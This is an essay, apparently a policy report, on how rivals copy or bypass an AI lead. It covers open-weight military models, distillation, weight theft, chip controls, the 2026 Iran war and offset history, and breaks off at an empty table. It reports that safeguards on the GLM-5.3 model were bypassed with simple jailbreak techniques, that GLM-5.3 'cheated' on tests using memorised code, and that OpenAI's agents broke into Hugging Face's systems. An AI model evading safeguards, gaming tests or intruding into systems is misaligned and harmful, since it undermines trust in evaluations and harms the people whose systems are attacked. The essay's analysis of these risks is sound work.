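A military can run an open-weight model on its own computers and train it further on military documents. The developer cannot monitor this use or cut it off.

In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described a model called ChatBIT, meant for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. They built it from Meta's open model Llama and about 100,000 records of military dialogue. When Reuters reported on the project that November, Meta said its licence forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce this against anyone who already had the weights.

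Chinese forces soon had strong domestic models to use instead. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders from that year in which military bodies referred to DeepSeek's models. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle, the P60, that it said could drive itself with DeepSeek's help. This is good evidence of what the Chinese military wants but weaker evidence of what it can do, since a tender is only a request and an arms maker's display is partly advertising. Open weights give a military general skill with language and code, but it must still do the slower work of collecting data and connecting the model to sensors and weapons.

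### How far open models are behind

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. The research organisation Epoch AI has made several such estimates and lists them with their dates in *Open-weight models*. The newest is Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers cyber attack. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the results of separate cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

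| Source | Date | Ability | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, two Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber, best open model | 6 to 7 months |

Open models' lag behind closed ones has changed from three to four months, which is too small a change to show that closed models are extending their lead. According to Epoch AI, the four-month average corresponds to 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on that index, but its uncertainty range of about 148 to 159 is wider than the 8-point gap.

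AISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best closed models from February. It also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this network as a closed model from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, did worse on the network than on the short tasks. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind, so AISI thinks the gap has narrowed. But its simulated networks had no active defenders, and it warns that the results apply only to cyber abilities. Nor can the results be used to predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

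A month or so later, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, and researchers reached different conclusions about how far behind it was. Barry estimates that it matched the best closed models of early 2026. However, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in a test of attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On that test, it was only about four months behind.

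Some of GLM-5.3's success may come from memory. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular. The model completed 3 of 13 multistage attacks, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that Irregular had hidden in open-source code. Code remembered from training helped in about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also use remembered code. Memory would help less against private military software, so tests on public code may overstate what both open and closed models could do in a war.

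### Distillation through a public service

Distillation lets a developer learn from a closed model without getting its weights. The developer opens accounts with the model's provider, asks a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model shows how well this can work. A smaller model that DeepSeek trained to reason by trial and error solved 47 percent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same model on R1's answers instead, it solved 73 percent.

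In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, and Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract the reasoning of its Gemini model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all accusing competitors, and outsiders can't check most of their evidence. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the copying helped. By Anthropic's figures, DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, so distilling Claude probably explains little of DeepSeek's overall progress.

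The copying developer still needs a good model to start from and enough chips to train it, and its model learns only from the answers it collects. Distillation also requires being able to query the original model. A military can therefore prevent almost all distillation of its targeting program by keeping it off public services, but it cannot do the same for the commercial models it uses for planning or analysis.

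### Stolen weights and trade secrets

The best-known loss of model weights happened in March 2023, when someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model on an internet forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Anyone could then run the model, but a leak of this kind exposes only one version.

Thieves can also take the designs of the computer systems that AI models run on. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while setting up his own company in China. A competitor with these documents could save some work but would still have to build the machines.

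A laboratory can make model weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave its network. At one megabit per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take six months instead of a few hours, which gives the laboratory a much better chance of noticing. The limit does not help against an insider who walks out with a disk. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to attack a laboratory and estimates that protection against the most capable states would take years to achieve.

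### EternalBlue, a stolen cyber weapon

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has already lost control of a cyber tool called EternalBlue, a program that used a flaw in Windows file sharing to take over computers remotely. The NSA kept it secret for years, but a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017.

North Korea and Russia both used EternalBlue without having spent anything on finding the flaw it exploited. North Korean hackers built it into WannaCry, a program that spread by itself and demanded payment to unlock files. WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 28 days after the leak, infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June, Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world and, by a White House estimate, did about $10 billion of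 damage.

A rival may not need a leak to copy a tool. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using a version of another NSA tool, DoublePulsar, since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tool after observing an American attack.

The leak gave others EternalBlue, but not the NSA's ability to find new flaws. EternalBlue became less useful as people installed the fix Microsoft had released in March 2017, a month before the leak. Someone who stole the weights of a strong cyber model, however, could use it to look for new flaws after defenders had fixed the old ones.

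### People and published research

Much of the knowledge behind AI is public. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Secrecy has not always delayed rivals for long. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, released in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores, and explained its method openly. This fits Horowitz's point that just knowing something is possible helps others build it.

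Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers or countries. In a 2025 study of more than 200 DeepSeek researchers, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that about a quarter had studied or worked in the United States. More than half had never left China for study or work, so stricter American visas would not have kept DeepSeek from hiring them.

Papers often leave out the failed experiments, the exact training data and the difficulties of keeping thousands of chips running together. A new employee may know some of this, but only about the part of the system they worked on. Neither is likely to reveal how a particular army has trained its officers to use AI.

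### Smuggled and rented chips

American rules forbid Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, so the companies have obtained them through intermediaries or rented computing time abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top importers of advanced American chips after Washington tightened its export controls on China.

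Some restricted chips have also reached China itself. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions the discovery of Nvidia's B300 chips in a data centre used by China Telecom. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have smuggled or rented.

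A buyer of smuggled chips does not learn how to make more. Rented chips are an even less secure supply, because the owner can withdraw them. In early November 2026 Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials raised concerns. A military would also put its secret data at risk by storing it on computers in another country.

### Restricting the release of cyber models

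A developer can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by choosing who may use it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and called it the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. The company gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They had a head start of about four months before GLM-5.3 came out in August.

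The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model. CAISI had written that the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 with some safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic bypassed them in 64 to 100 percent of attempts using simple techniques. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones.

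Finding flaws early helps only if users install the fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw used by EternalBlue two months before WannaCry, but many users had still not installed it when the attack came.

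Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI disagrees, because a criminal group can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. His argument is stronger for old, rarely updated machines than for a company like Hugging Face, which has skilled engineers. According to the same article, the White House's voluntary reviews of models for cyber risk reportedly do not cover open ones.

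### Chip export controls in 2026

Washington both loosened and tightened its chip controls in 2026. In January it began to consider, case by case, sales to China of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the rental of chips abroad. BIS (2026) said this was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

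The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a small amount of computing power. ChinaTalk puts the limit at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Data centres that already rent more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. The rule also removes an earlier export control on model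 weights, which was part of a set of rules that BIS said in 2025 it would not enforce.

ChinaTalk estimates that renting abroad provides about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. In its model, every 10 percentage points of rented power that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay in China's frontier computing power by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to stop somewhat more than half of the rented power to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative and expects a smaller delay in what Chinese models can do, because distillation and theft would partly make up for the lost computing power.

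The rule could stop much less than that. ChinaTalk reports that the rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States and exempts chips used only to recommend content, which may help the owner of a video platform. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority to control a service, since BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power fell outside its rules. China's foreign ministry has threatened countermeasures.

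These controls affect narrow military AI unevenly. They could slow a state that wants to train a leading cyber model, but a military needs far fewer chips to train a program that recognises tanks, and can run it on a Jetson module in the drone.

### Can restrictions make a lead permanent?

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, thinks such measures can lengthen a lead but not make it permanent. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), he argues that training the most advanced models will become more expensive, while better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to reproduce any given capability. Export controls can keep better chips from a rival but cannot stop algorithms from improving.

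Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that keeping millions of chips from China could leave the United States and its allies as the only owners of the most powerful models, at least for a while. He wrote that the lead might last if those models helped to build better ones. In May 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure because they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Both men's companies had a financial interest in the policy.

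The lag figures fit Scharre's view best so far. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, and the best open models, most of them Chinese, are still only months behind. This does not show the controls have failed, because nobody knows how close Chinese developers would be without them.

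## How weaker sides avoid a stronger side's strengths

A state that can neither copy nor counter the leader's weapons can still bypass them. It might accept that the leader's drones will keep hitting their targets, and try to get what it wants another way. This can be the quickest response because it often relies on weapons and methods the weaker side already has.

### Four ways around a stronger force

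The simplest method is to hide and disperse. A targeting program can find only what its sensors detect, and an expensive bomb achieves little against three men and a truck. Guerrillas hide in forests or among civilians, and states put missiles in tunnels. Hiding from a machine can be easy. Steckler mentions US Marines who got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

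A weaker side can also attack valuable targets with cheap weapons. Ukraine lost most of its small navy early in the war and could not have fought the Russian Black Sea Fleet ship against ship. From October 2022 it sent explosive drone boats, costing perhaps $250,000 to $300,000 each, against the fleet in port and at sea. In early 2024 these boats sank a missile corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship in about five weeks. By then, Russia had moved most of its larger ships from Sevastopol to ports further east, and Ukraine was exporting grain by sea again. Ukrainian cruise missiles also did much of the damage to the fleet. The Russian ships could still fire long-range missiles at Ukrainian cities, but they could no longer safely control the western Black Sea.

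Weaker sides can also use attacks that cost much less to carry out than to prevent. After American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, Iraqi insurgents mostly avoided open battle and buried bombs along the roads that American vehicles had to use. A bomb might cost a few hundred dollars, while the Pentagon eventually spent more than $40 billion on mine-resistant trucks for Iraq and Afghanistan. Roadside bombs caused about half of American combat deaths in Iraq. When American jammers blocked radio triggers, bomb makers switched to wires and pressure plates. But the bombs did not give the insurgents control of Iraq, and attacks fell sharply in 2007 and 2008, when more American troops arrived and many Sunni fighters changed sides.

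Finally, a weaker side can try to last until its opponent no longer wants to fight. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences describes the weaker side in such wars as surviving to gain time, and using that time to gain leverage. Hiding, cheap attacks and unequal costs all help it survive, but they bring success only if the stronger side is more willing to stop fighting.

### Why the stronger side may give up first

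In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Mack (1975) asks why industrial powers that had easily crushed colonial resistance in the 19th century began to lose after the Second World War. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000, but after 1946 it sent nearly 200,000 soldiers and still had to leave by 1954.

Mack's answer starts from what each side could lose. The Vietnamese could not invade France, but France could occupy Vietnam. The war was therefore "total" for the Vietnamese and "limited" for the French, whose government could not ask the whole country to mobilise for it. At the height of the ground war, American troops in Vietnam amounted to less than a quarter of one percent of the US population, and the limit on sending more was political.

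In Mack's account, the weaker side wins by wearing down its opponent's political ability to continue, and it can do this while losing battles. French forces destroyed the rebel network in Algiers, but their use of torture helped turn people in France against the war, and France gave up within four years.

A better targeting program might help its owner fight for longer, even though it does not give the owner a stronger reason to fight. Casualties are a major cause of war-weariness, and machines can replace some soldiers. *Ghost in the Machine*, an essay on unmanned warfare, argues that wars with more machines and fewer people could be easier to start and harder to finish. If so, AI may weaken the political pressure in Mack's theory without making victory more likely.

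### When the two sides fight differently

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) argues that strategy explains these outcomes better than unequal stakes do. He objects that a strong state can persuade itself that a distant war is vital, as the United States did in Vietnam. Unequal stakes also do not explain why some lopsided wars end quickly, or why weaker sides have won increasingly often against similarly superior opponents.

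He divides strategies into direct ones, which target the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones, which target its will to fight. For the weaker side, the indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare. For the stronger side it is what he calls barbarism, meaning systematic violations of the laws of war, especially attacks on civilians. He predicts these results:

| Stronger side's strategy | Weaker side defends directly | Weaker side uses guerrilla warfare |
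|---|---|---|
| Attacks the enemy's forces | Stronger side wins quickly | Weaker side wins slowly |
| Attacks civilians or breaks the enemy's will by bombing | Weaker side wins | Stronger side wins |

The Russian conquest of the Caucasus is his example of the last combination. Chechen fighters struck Russian columns, then hid in thick beech forest. The Russians cut down thousands of trees, brought heavy artillery within range of the mountain strongholds, and ended the resistance in 1859. AI that could reliably find hidden fighters or missile launchers would also remove an enemy's cover, so better AI probably threatens hiding more than any other form of circumvention.

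Arreguín-Toft tested his predictions on wars from 1800 to 1998. The stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, and the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which they used opposite approaches. Same-approach wars lasted 2.7 years on average, compared with 4.9 years for opposite-approach wars.

The main problem is that the results of some wars may have influenced how he classified them. He counted a bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker kept accepting civilian deaths after its own damage assessments cast serious doubt on the campaign. This makes a failing campaign more likely to be classified as barbarism, which his theory expects to fail against a direct defence. He also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, and assigned a single type to each war that involved several strategies. This last choice does not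 seem to create the pattern, which is stronger when he counts the phases of such wars separately. Weaker sides won 78 percent of the opposite-approach phases.

Another weakness is the small number of opposite-approach wars. In a summary of Arreguín-Toft's later book, the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reports only 22, compared with 151 same-approach wars. By his percentages, the weaker side won about 14 of the 22. If three of those wins had been losses, the two sides would have won equally often. Weaker sides also won about 35 same-approach wars, so most of their victories came in wars that the theory predicted they would lose.

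The two sides also do not choose their strategies independently. *Civilized Barbarism*, a study of 193 colonial wars, found that colonial powers were more likely to harm civilians when their opponents used guerrilla tactics. The conditions that lead a weaker side to use guerrilla warfare, such as good terrain or popular support, may also affect who wins.

These win rates also say little about technology. Arreguín-Toft measures power by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces, then halving the stronger side's total to allow for its other commitments. A war enters his data only if the stronger side still has at least five times as much power. With about 340 million people and 1.3 million active troops against Iran's roughly 90 million people and 600,000 troops, the United States comes out at

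(340 × 1.3 ÷ 2) ÷ (90 × 0.6) ≈ 4.1

The 2026 war would therefore fall just short of his threshold, despite the enormous difference in aircraft, satellites and software. His results support the idea that a weaker side can gain by refusing to fight on its opponent's terms, but we cannot use 63 percent as the chance of defeating an AI leader.

### AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the campaign, the US military used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The system combined intelligence from many sources, ranked targets, produced their coordinates and recommended weapons. A commander then had to approve each strike. Feldstein (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*, reports that the whole process took "four clicks".

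Steckler's figures for Maven count the targets that staff could process in a day, which rose from under 100 to 1,000 and then 5,000. Feldstein quotes a book on Project Maven that gives the same figures for targets the United States could hit. Processing is the more plausible meaning, because the number of hits also depends on aircraft, missiles and bombs.

American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 by the ceasefire on 8 April, an average of about 330 a day. At 5,000 a day, Maven could have processed the whole list in less than three days. According to Feldstein, American planners had largely run out of high-value targets by the ceasefire, so processing targets faster would probably have gained them little.

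AI clearly saved labour. Feldstein reports that the Pentagon needed 2,000 people working around the clock to generate about 20,000 strikes in the 2003 Iraq war, while by 2020 twenty soldiers using Maven could handle the same volume. But the United States could already bomb on a similar scale before it had Maven. Maven's most distinctive contribution in 2026 may have been speed on the first day, when Iran had the least time to move or hide anything.

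Speed is also a disadvantage if officers approve bad targets. In 2024 the Pentagon set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which for a team of twenty means one decision per person every 72 seconds. Feldstein argues that such short deadlines push officers towards approving targets even when they are unsure. During the war an American strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 children, though this alone does not show that Maven chose the wrong target. Civilian deaths can strengthen a country's resistance and reduce support for the attacker abroad.

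### Iran's missiles and drones

Iran could fight back without understanding Maven because its own drone industry had produced thousands of cheap weapons. Feldstein and Foreign Affairs both report that Iran had launched more than 4,400 drones by the ceasefire, but Feldstein counts about 1,300 missiles, while Foreign Affairs counts 2,200.

Iran went around American strengths but also did some damage to them directly. Its strikes damaged or destroyed at least 228 military structures and pieces of equipment around the Middle East. They destroyed an American E-3, a flying radar and command post worth $540 million, on the ground at a Saudi air base, and a $300 million radar in Jordan that guided the THAAD missile-defence system.

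It also attacked the economies of America's partners. Feldstein reports hits on more than eighty energy facilities, a third of which were severely damaged. The attacks stopped 17 percent of Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas, a loss he estimates at $20 billion a year in revenue. Refineries are vulnerable to such attacks because they are large and flammable and can't be hidden or moved.

American and Israeli attacks may still have limited what Iran could do. Iran launched over 2,000 drones in the first week, or nearly 300 a day, but only about 75 a day over the rest of the campaign. Iran may have lost launchers, or it may have been saving drones for a longer war. Its accuracy improved over the same period, probably with Russian help in finding targets.

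Much of Iran's missile force also survived or soon recovered. American intelligence reports from the spring indicated that Iran had regained the use of most of its missile sites and launchers, including 30 of the 33 sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Bombs can block a tunnel entrance without destroying the missiles inside, and bulldozers can clear the entrance.

### What it cost to stop them

Analysts often describe this kind of fighting with a cost-exchange ratio:

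cost-exchange ratio = (interceptors fired × price of each) ÷ price of the attacking weapon

An American PAC-3 interceptor for the Patriot system costs about $3.7 million, and crews normally fire two at each incoming weapon. Against a $35,000 Shahed drone, the ratio is

(2 × $3.7 million) ÷ $35,000 ≈ 211

The cost ratio is about 5 to 1 against an Iranian ballistic missile costing $1.5 million. The most extreme ratios come from using a Patriot against a drone, and defenders can avoid many of them by using guns, jammers or cheap interceptor drones. Feldstein quotes the chief executive of the drone maker Hylio, who put the ratio at 10 to 1 at best and perhaps 60 or 70 to 1, in Iran's favour. Selling drones may bias his estimate, but a calculation with list prices can easily give a ratio even worse for the defender.

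The ratio leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects. If two Patriots that together cost $7.4 million reduce the chance of losing a $300 million radar by more than 2.5 percentage points, they are worth firing even at a $35,000 drone. Supply is the more serious problem, because countries in the region fired over 800 Patriot missiles in the first days of the war and factories cannot replace them nearly as fast. The United States also used more than 1,000 Tomahawks and about half its stock of extended-range stealth cruise missiles, which it would need in a war with China.

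The ratio also reverses if it covers the whole war. By mid-May analysts put the American cost of the campaign at more than $25 billion. Feldstein puts the damage to Iran's economy at $270 billion, or 57 percent of its annual output. Iran made its opponents spend more than it did in the air-defence battle, but it suffered much greater losses overall. By Mack's argument, whether that was a bad bargain for Iran depends on how much each government was willing to bear.

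### The Strait of Hormuz

About a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war. On the first day of fighting, Iran declared the strait closed to "hostile" shipping, and it enforced the closure with mines, drones, small boats and anti-ship missiles. In the window model, T(bypass) was close to zero because Iran had bought or built what it needed long before. A state can prepare this kind of response in peacetime, as China did with anti-ship missiles after watching the 1991 Gulf War.

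Iran can keep ships away without sinking many of them. Outlook India's *Strait of Hormuz Shipping Crisis* cites industry figures from July, when war-risk insurance had reached 7.5 to 10 percent of a ship's value, or about $21 million for a large crude tanker. The acting US Navy secretary told the Senate in November that insuring one crossing cost $64 million, up from $54,000 before the war, but he did not explain the figure.

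The April ceasefire did not settle the conflict. The two governments negotiated a sixty-day ceasefire in mid-June, but it had collapsed by mid-July (Ferragamo, *The Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Both sides resumed their strikes, and the United States resumed its blockade of Iranian shipping. On 16 July only three commodity vessels crossed the strait, down from about 125 a day before the war (MarineLink, *US-Iran Attacks Escalation Chokes Hormuz Shipping*, 2026). In August the United States said it could keep up the blockade indefinitely, while a senior Iranian source saw no progress in the talks (Saul, Stewart and Ali, *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*, 2026).

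The Strait of Hormuz was still dangerous at the end of November. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) reports that 17 tankers had been struck there since the start of the month. Iran had also begun to hit some ships again after a first attack, and at least six had been struck two or more times, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026). That article, which summarises a Financial Times report, describes the attacks of October and November as the most intense since the war began.

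Estimates of traffic vary widely because many ships now cross without broadcasting their position. Ships that broadcast it averaged 5.4 crossings a day in the last week of November, about 6 percent of normal. A British count that includes ships reporting to the US Navy recorded 308 crossings in the week to 11 November, or 44 a day, which was still about 65 percent below the prewar level.

The American navy has partly reopened the route by escorting ships. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* reports an American claim that more than 4,000 commercial vessels have crossed under military protection in recent months. Iran says it controls the strait and will not reopen it until Washington meets its conditions. Iran cannot stop all crossings but can make them dangerous and expensive, and the United States can protect many ships without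 being able to restore normal trade.

### Does the war show the limits of an AI lead?

Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes but did not produce strategic success. Foreign Affairs wrote in June that the United States had not achieved its objectives, and *Paul Scharre* (2026) wrote there in July that Iran "appears to have emerged with the advantage". On this reading, the war is a clear example of a rival bypassing a narrow lead, because Iran could still close a strait even though it had nothing to match Maven.

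A defender of the campaign could answer that American aims were limited, or too unclear to call it a failure. If the aim was to weaken Iran's armed forces, the United States largely succeeded, since it badly damaged the Iranian navy and the attacks killed most of the country's senior leaders. If the aim was a new government or safe passage through the strait, the campaign has failed so far.

The political scientist Patricia Sullivan found that major powers succeeded in 75 percent of interventions with aims they could achieve by "brute force", according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*. Those interventions lasted 15 months on average. When major powers needed the target to comply, they succeeded less than half the time, and the interventions lasted 36 months on average. American forces can sink an Iranian ship without Iran's consent, but they cannot make shipowners feel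 safe while Iran still wants to attack them. Maven helps far more with sinking ships than with making shipowners feel safe.

Iran's losses are a good reason not to call it the winner. At least 1,700 people had died there by May, and the economic damage will last for years. Its leverage also hurts Iran, since the blockade keeps many of its own exports from leaving. But the government was fighting for its existence and survived, which may matter more to it than the damage.

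Mack's theory explains part of this outcome, since Iran's leaders had far more at stake than Washington did. But Foreign Affairs counts only seven American service members killed in the first 39 days, so American casualties explain little of the pressure to stop. That pressure came more from energy prices, dwindling missile stocks and damage to the Gulf states. A country that replaces its soldiers with machines would still be exposed to all three.

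Arreguín-Toft's coding rules would overstate how certain the result is. If the war counted as asymmetric, he would record it as an American defeat only because it is still going on. The outcome might look different if either Iran or the United States accepted the other's terms next year.

One war would be weak evidence even if its outcome had been clear, and nobody can rerun it without Maven to see how much the program added to American airpower.

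Iran also has an unusual location. It lies beside a sea route that carries a fifth of the world's oil, and its rich, vulnerable neighbours are within range of cheap drones. A landlocked country with the same weapons could still hide its launchers and make its enemy spend heavily on interceptors, but it would have much less bargaining power.

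## How long American offset strategies kept their advantage

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and its allies had more soldiers and tanks in Europe than NATO. The United States twice tried to make up for this with better weapons, an approach analysts now call an offset strategy. In 2014 the Pentagon announced the Third Offset, which was aimed at China and Russia and based largely on robotics and AI.

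*A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) notes that the first two offset strategies were numbered only later, and that supporters of the 2014 plan used their history to promote it. The name "Third Offset" implies that the first two worked. The Soviet bloc never invaded Western Europe, so nobody knows whether either strategy would have stopped an invasion, but it is easier to say how long their technologies stayed ahead.

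### Nuclear weapons under Eisenhower's New Look

Eisenhower became president in 1953 and wanted to defend Western Europe without paying for an army as large as the Soviet one. His policy, the New Look, grew out of an exercise called Project Solarium. According to Kantz, a US Air Force major, the exercise compared three courses of action against the Soviet Union. Under the New Look, the United States would rely on large nuclear bombs for Soviet cities and bases and on smaller ones for the battlefield. The US nuclear stockpile grew from about 1,200 weapons in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

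The Soviet Union began to copy the smaller weapons almost at once. By 1954 it had a nuclear bomb that light aircraft could carry, and that September it exploded a nuclear bomb during an exercise in which about 45,000 troops practised attacking across the blast area. NATO also faced the problem that it would have to use many of its battlefield weapons on its own territory. In its 1955 exercise Carte Blanche, it simulated 335 nuclear explosions, mostly over Germany, and estimated that 1.7 million Germans would die.

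In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States. After that, an American president who threatened nuclear war over Europe had to expect a nuclear attack at home. The United States had more warheads than the Soviet Union until about 1978, but the New Look had lost much of its value by the end of the 1950s. The Kennedy administration began strengthening conventional forces again in 1961.

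### Precision weapons, stealth and battle networks

By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet bloc still had far more tanks. Harold Brown, the defence secretary from 1977 to 1981, and William Perry, his head of research, wanted to stop a Soviet invasion without using nuclear weapons. They planned to destroy the second wave of Soviet troops on the roads before it reached the front.

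In one of their projects, Assault Breaker, a radar aircraft would find tank columns far behind the front and send their positions to a ground station. A missile would then fly to the area and release smaller weapons that homed in on individual tanks. A system that links sensors, commanders and weapons in this way is called a battle network. Perry's engineers could build one because American computers and electronics were well ahead of Soviet ones.

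They also developed stealth aircraft, whose shape and coatings send very little of a radar's energy back to it. The range R at which a radar detects an aircraft depends on σ, a measure of how strongly the aircraft reflects radar waves:

R ∝ σ^(1/4)

To cut the detection range to a tenth, designers must therefore reduce the aircraft's radar reflection by a factor of 10,000. A radar that would normally detect the aircraft 300 kilometres away then detects it at 30. This leaves gaps between an air-defence network's radars that the aircraft can fly through. The reduction in range is smaller for long-wavelength radars, which many air forces regarded as old-fashioned.

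### The 1991 Gulf War

The weapons designed for Europe had their greatest success in the Gulf War. Iraq had occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition attacked on 17 January 1991. It bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks and then defeated them on the ground in 100 hours. F-117 stealth aircraft attacked Baghdad from the first night, and Iraq shot none of them down. Fewer than 150 Americans died in battle.

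Iraq was an unusually convenient opponent. Its army sat in open desert with mostly Soviet equipment and had no answer to aircraft that bombed accurately from beyond the reach of its guns. The coalition also had five months to move troops and supplies into Saudi ports and airfields, which Iraq barely attacked. The American aim was limited too. Like Bismarck against Austria in 1866, President George H. W. Bush stopped once he had achieved his aim, liberating Kuwait, and left Saddam Hussein in power.

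The new weapons contributed less than the television pictures suggested. Only about 8 percent of the bombs and missiles were guided. The air force claimed that F-117s hit with 80 percent of their bombs, but Congress's audit office put the figure between 41 and 60 percent. There was no confirmed case of aircraft destroying one of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, and one Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks. Stephen Biddle's explanation that the coalition won mainly through greater skill also fits much of the ground fighting.

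Still, no other state could have defeated Iraq the way the United States did in 1991, and the quick capture of Baghdad in 2003 showed that the United States had kept that ability.

### How long each technology stayed ahead

| Technology | First fielding | First major combat use | First notable counter | First comparable rival system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
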